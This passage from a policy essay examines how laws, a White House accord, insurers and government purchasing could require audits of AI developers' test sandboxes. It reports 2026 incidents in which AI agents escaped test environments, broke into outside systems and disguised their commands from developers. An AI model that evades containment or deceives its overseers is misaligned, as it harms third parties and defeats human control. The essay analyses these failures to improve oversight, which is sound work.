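The auditor's access could also be too narrow for a containment test. Developers must provide all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish, but may require the auditor to read them on site without taking copies. "Materials" most naturally means documents. An auditor could argue that the word includes an account on a test machine, but a developer could refuse to provide one, and no court has yet decided the question.

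The developer largely determines what the auditor measures. The Act requires each company to follow its own framework, so the NYU centre describes the audits as confirming compliance with the companies' own standards. If a company's framework commits it to a connection test before every run, a missing test is a breach, but it may not be one if the framework only describes the company's approach to internal risks in two vague paragraphs.

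### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should establish:

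1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

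This is a sensible design. It pairs an internal audit team with an outside auditor and lets both report to the board without going through the people running the tests. It covers training as well as deployment, and several of this year's escapes began during training.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published the first ones after a meeting with the companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and, as Stan reports, announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about board committees is weaker, as the companies "will aim" to convene them by that date, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

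A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if no audit has been done. The auditor will also start a month before the standards are due, and each company apparently writes its own standards. The published terms set no penalties, no qualifications or minimum access for auditors, and no deadline for finishing audits. They also do not require a company to show the findings to the government or the public.

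Some important operators did not sign, including Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models. Irregular and the UK's AISI, which ran some of the environments that failed over the summer, did not sign either.

*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. The leaders of its AI task force have since taken a sterner tone, warning companies in October that they would not tolerate late incident reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

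### What Congress has considered

Senator Mark Warner tried to pass an AI safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, on the day the companies signed the accord. He asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports, citing Warner's office, that Senator Ted Cruz objected.

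It may be the bill that Sen. Warner's office (2026) published in July, which would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST. Another Warner bill, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Such reviews are currently voluntary under a June executive order, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

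Senate negotiators from both parties have discussed a stronger draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed *The FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* says it would require independent audits of large frontier developers. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry. No state law requires an equivalent review. The office could spot patterns that a single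 audit would miss, such as developers repeatedly replacing their harshest auditors.

All of these bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though members can reintroduce them.

### Whether a test sandbox is covered

Most of these rules concern products or very large disasters, while the failures of 2026 happened during testing and did modest damage. The table shows how each regime would treat an audit finding about a sandbox.

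| Regime | Is containment within scope? | Who receives the finding? | Can anyone stop a deployment because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Partly, as a risk of internal use | The public, in summary; a state office receives summaries of internal risk | No, the state can only seek penalties |
| EU, high-risk systems | Barely; testing before sale is mostly exempt | The maker and any notified body; authorities on request | Yes, a notified body can refuse a certificate and authorities can order a withdrawal |
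| EU, general-purpose models | Partly, as security | The AI Office | Yes, the Commission can demand restrictions or withdrawal |
| Illinois | As far as the developer's framework covers it | The developer; then the state and the public, with redactions | No, the state can only seek penalties |
| White House accord | Yes, explicitly | The board committee | Only the company |

The American state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. A model "evading the control" of its developer counts only if it could contribute to harm on that scale. A developer might reasonably include its sandboxes in its framework on this basis, but it might also decide that a break-in at a small company's website is far below the threshold.

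Incident reporting rules are narrower still. In Illinois and New York, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face attack would not qualify on that basis. It might qualify under a clause on models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, since OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands. But the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and whether it did is open to dispute. The FRONTIER Act defines incidents more broadly, and three of its four triggers require no harm.

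Vendors' test environments are the hardest to classify under these laws. In both states, giving a model to a third party mainly to evaluate it is not "deployment", so the developer does not have to publish a report. Developers must send the state regular summaries of risks from "internal use", but the laws do not specify whether a test on a vendor's network counts as internal. Irregular trains no frontier models, so the laws apply to its machines only through its customers.

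The EU has a similar gap because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That definition would probably exclude the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The code's reporting rules are more useful once a model is on the market, since signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

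The accord describes the summer's failures more directly than any of these laws. In the December statement, the companies promise controls so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor hired under the accord would therefore have good grounds to ask for every sandbox, including those at vendors. If the company refused, the auditor could only complain to the board.

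### After an adverse finding

Suppose an Illinois auditor discovers in March 2028 that a vendor's test machines can reach the internet. If this breaches the developer's framework, the auditor's report must describe and explain the deviation and include any recommendations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Those offices can ask for further access, but even then the Act lets the developer keep its redactions.

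The audit provisions don't require the developer to close the connection or stop testing in the meantime. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Most developers would close the connection at once, as Anthropic and AISI halted their tests this summer. The provisions are weakest when the developer and the auditor disagree about whether there is a fault. OpenAI's staff might have disagreed with an auditor in June, when they saw no need to stop the run.

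The EU's audit rules for large online platforms, to which Cooley compares the Illinois law, handle disagreement better. A platform that receives a less than fully positive audit has one month to adopt a report saying how it will carry out the recommendations. If it rejects one, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative. The platform therefore has to make a decision that somebody signs, and a regulator doesn't have to judge every technical point.

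The European Commission has much stronger powers over AI models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose ones. It can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But withdrawing a widely used model is drastic, and the Commission may be as reluctant to do it as Defra was to close Pirbright.

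Penalizing every fault harshly would also be a mistake, because companies would have more reason to hire auditors who find nothing, and their lawyers would discourage staff from writing down problems. The heavier penalties should be for developers that conceal a finding or keep running agents in a sandbox they know to be open. A finding alone should lead the developer to pause the agents in that sandbox and test it again, which takes an honest operator a few hours.

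### Voluntary promises and binding law

Speed is the main advantage of a voluntary scheme. The accord's signatories are supposed to have auditors three months after signing, whereas the Illinois requirement doesn't start until 2028 and the EU has already postponed its high-risk rules for the listed purposes by 16 months. A voluntary commitment is also easier to revise than a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force. Auditors are still working out how to examine these companies, so a law that fixed a detailed method now could become obsolete too.

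Trump argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, and he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Complexity does make some questions hard to answer, such as whether a model hides its abilities, but it doesn't make it hard to check whether a sandbox has an open connection.

The companies' record is also mixed. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported from internal emails that, months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. A developer that checks carefully can fall behind one that doesn't, and a voluntary scheme doesn't remove that pressure. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center blames this race for unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public, and wants legal liability and regulation to change it. A binding rule would delay every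 developer it covers equally.

Legal audit requirements can also disappear, as New York's audit clause did. A federal law could cancel the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place, if Congress revives the Senate draft and keeps its override of state laws. That might be a worthwhile trade if the federal law included real inspection powers, but not if it only required companies to publish frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such frameworks in American states and abroad.

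The two approaches can coexist. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord industry self-regulation but notes that it mentions possible future "laws or regulations". The heads of Anthropic and Meta, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, both described the accord as a start. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that OpenAI had already proposed a federal framework in June, built partly on the state laws. The first audits under the accord could show lawmakers which tests are practical, if the companies publish enough about them.

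A short law could meanwhile cover the parts that are already clear and don't depend on settling how to measure a model's alignment. It could require a connection test before each high-risk run, give an outside auditor the right to repeat the test on any machine, including a vendor's, and make the operator pause if the test fails.

### Insurers and government buyers

Insurers have made industries safer before. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because preventing explosions saved it money. An AI insurer could similarly require a containment audit before selling a policy, as Brundage expects.

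Whether it would bother depends on how much it stands to pay. Suppose a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of a break-in that costs the insurer $100 million, and an audit halves that chance. The audit saves the insurer an expected $1 million a year:

> (0.02 − 0.01) × $100 million = $1 million

That saving is more than the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their simplest audit. If the policy pays at most $10 million, the audit saves the insurer only $100,000, which is less than it costs. The risk figures here are invented, and real insurers have very little data for estimating the actual risks.

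Insurers also pay only for losses that their customers are legally liable for, and it is unsettled who is liable for an agent's actions. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach under a Californian computer-fraud law. The claimants argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus. If the courts hold developers responsible, insurers will have a much stronger reason to inspect sandboxes, but they could also exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

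One faulty set of environments at Irregular, a vendor shared by four developers, led to break-ins during tests for all four. An insurer that covered all of them could face claims from each at once, so it would have good reason to check the vendor directly. A single developer's auditor may not be able to do that thoroughly. However, no insurer could pay the full cost of the largest disasters, so developers would need an incentive other than insurance to prevent them.

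Governments can require audits faster through purchasing contracts than through legislation. FedRAMP already requires cloud companies to undergo an independent security assessment before federal agencies use their services. According to Sen. Warner's office (2026), one of his July bills would apply purchasing rules to AI by barring federal agencies from buying systems that can generate child sexual abuse material. The bill doesn't address containment, but a similar clause could require a recent outside test of every environment where the supplier runs unreleased models.

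The clause would have to name those environments, since an audit of the finished product would not cover them. The agency would also have to be willing to do without the model if the supplier failed, which is easier when at least two suppliers can do the job.
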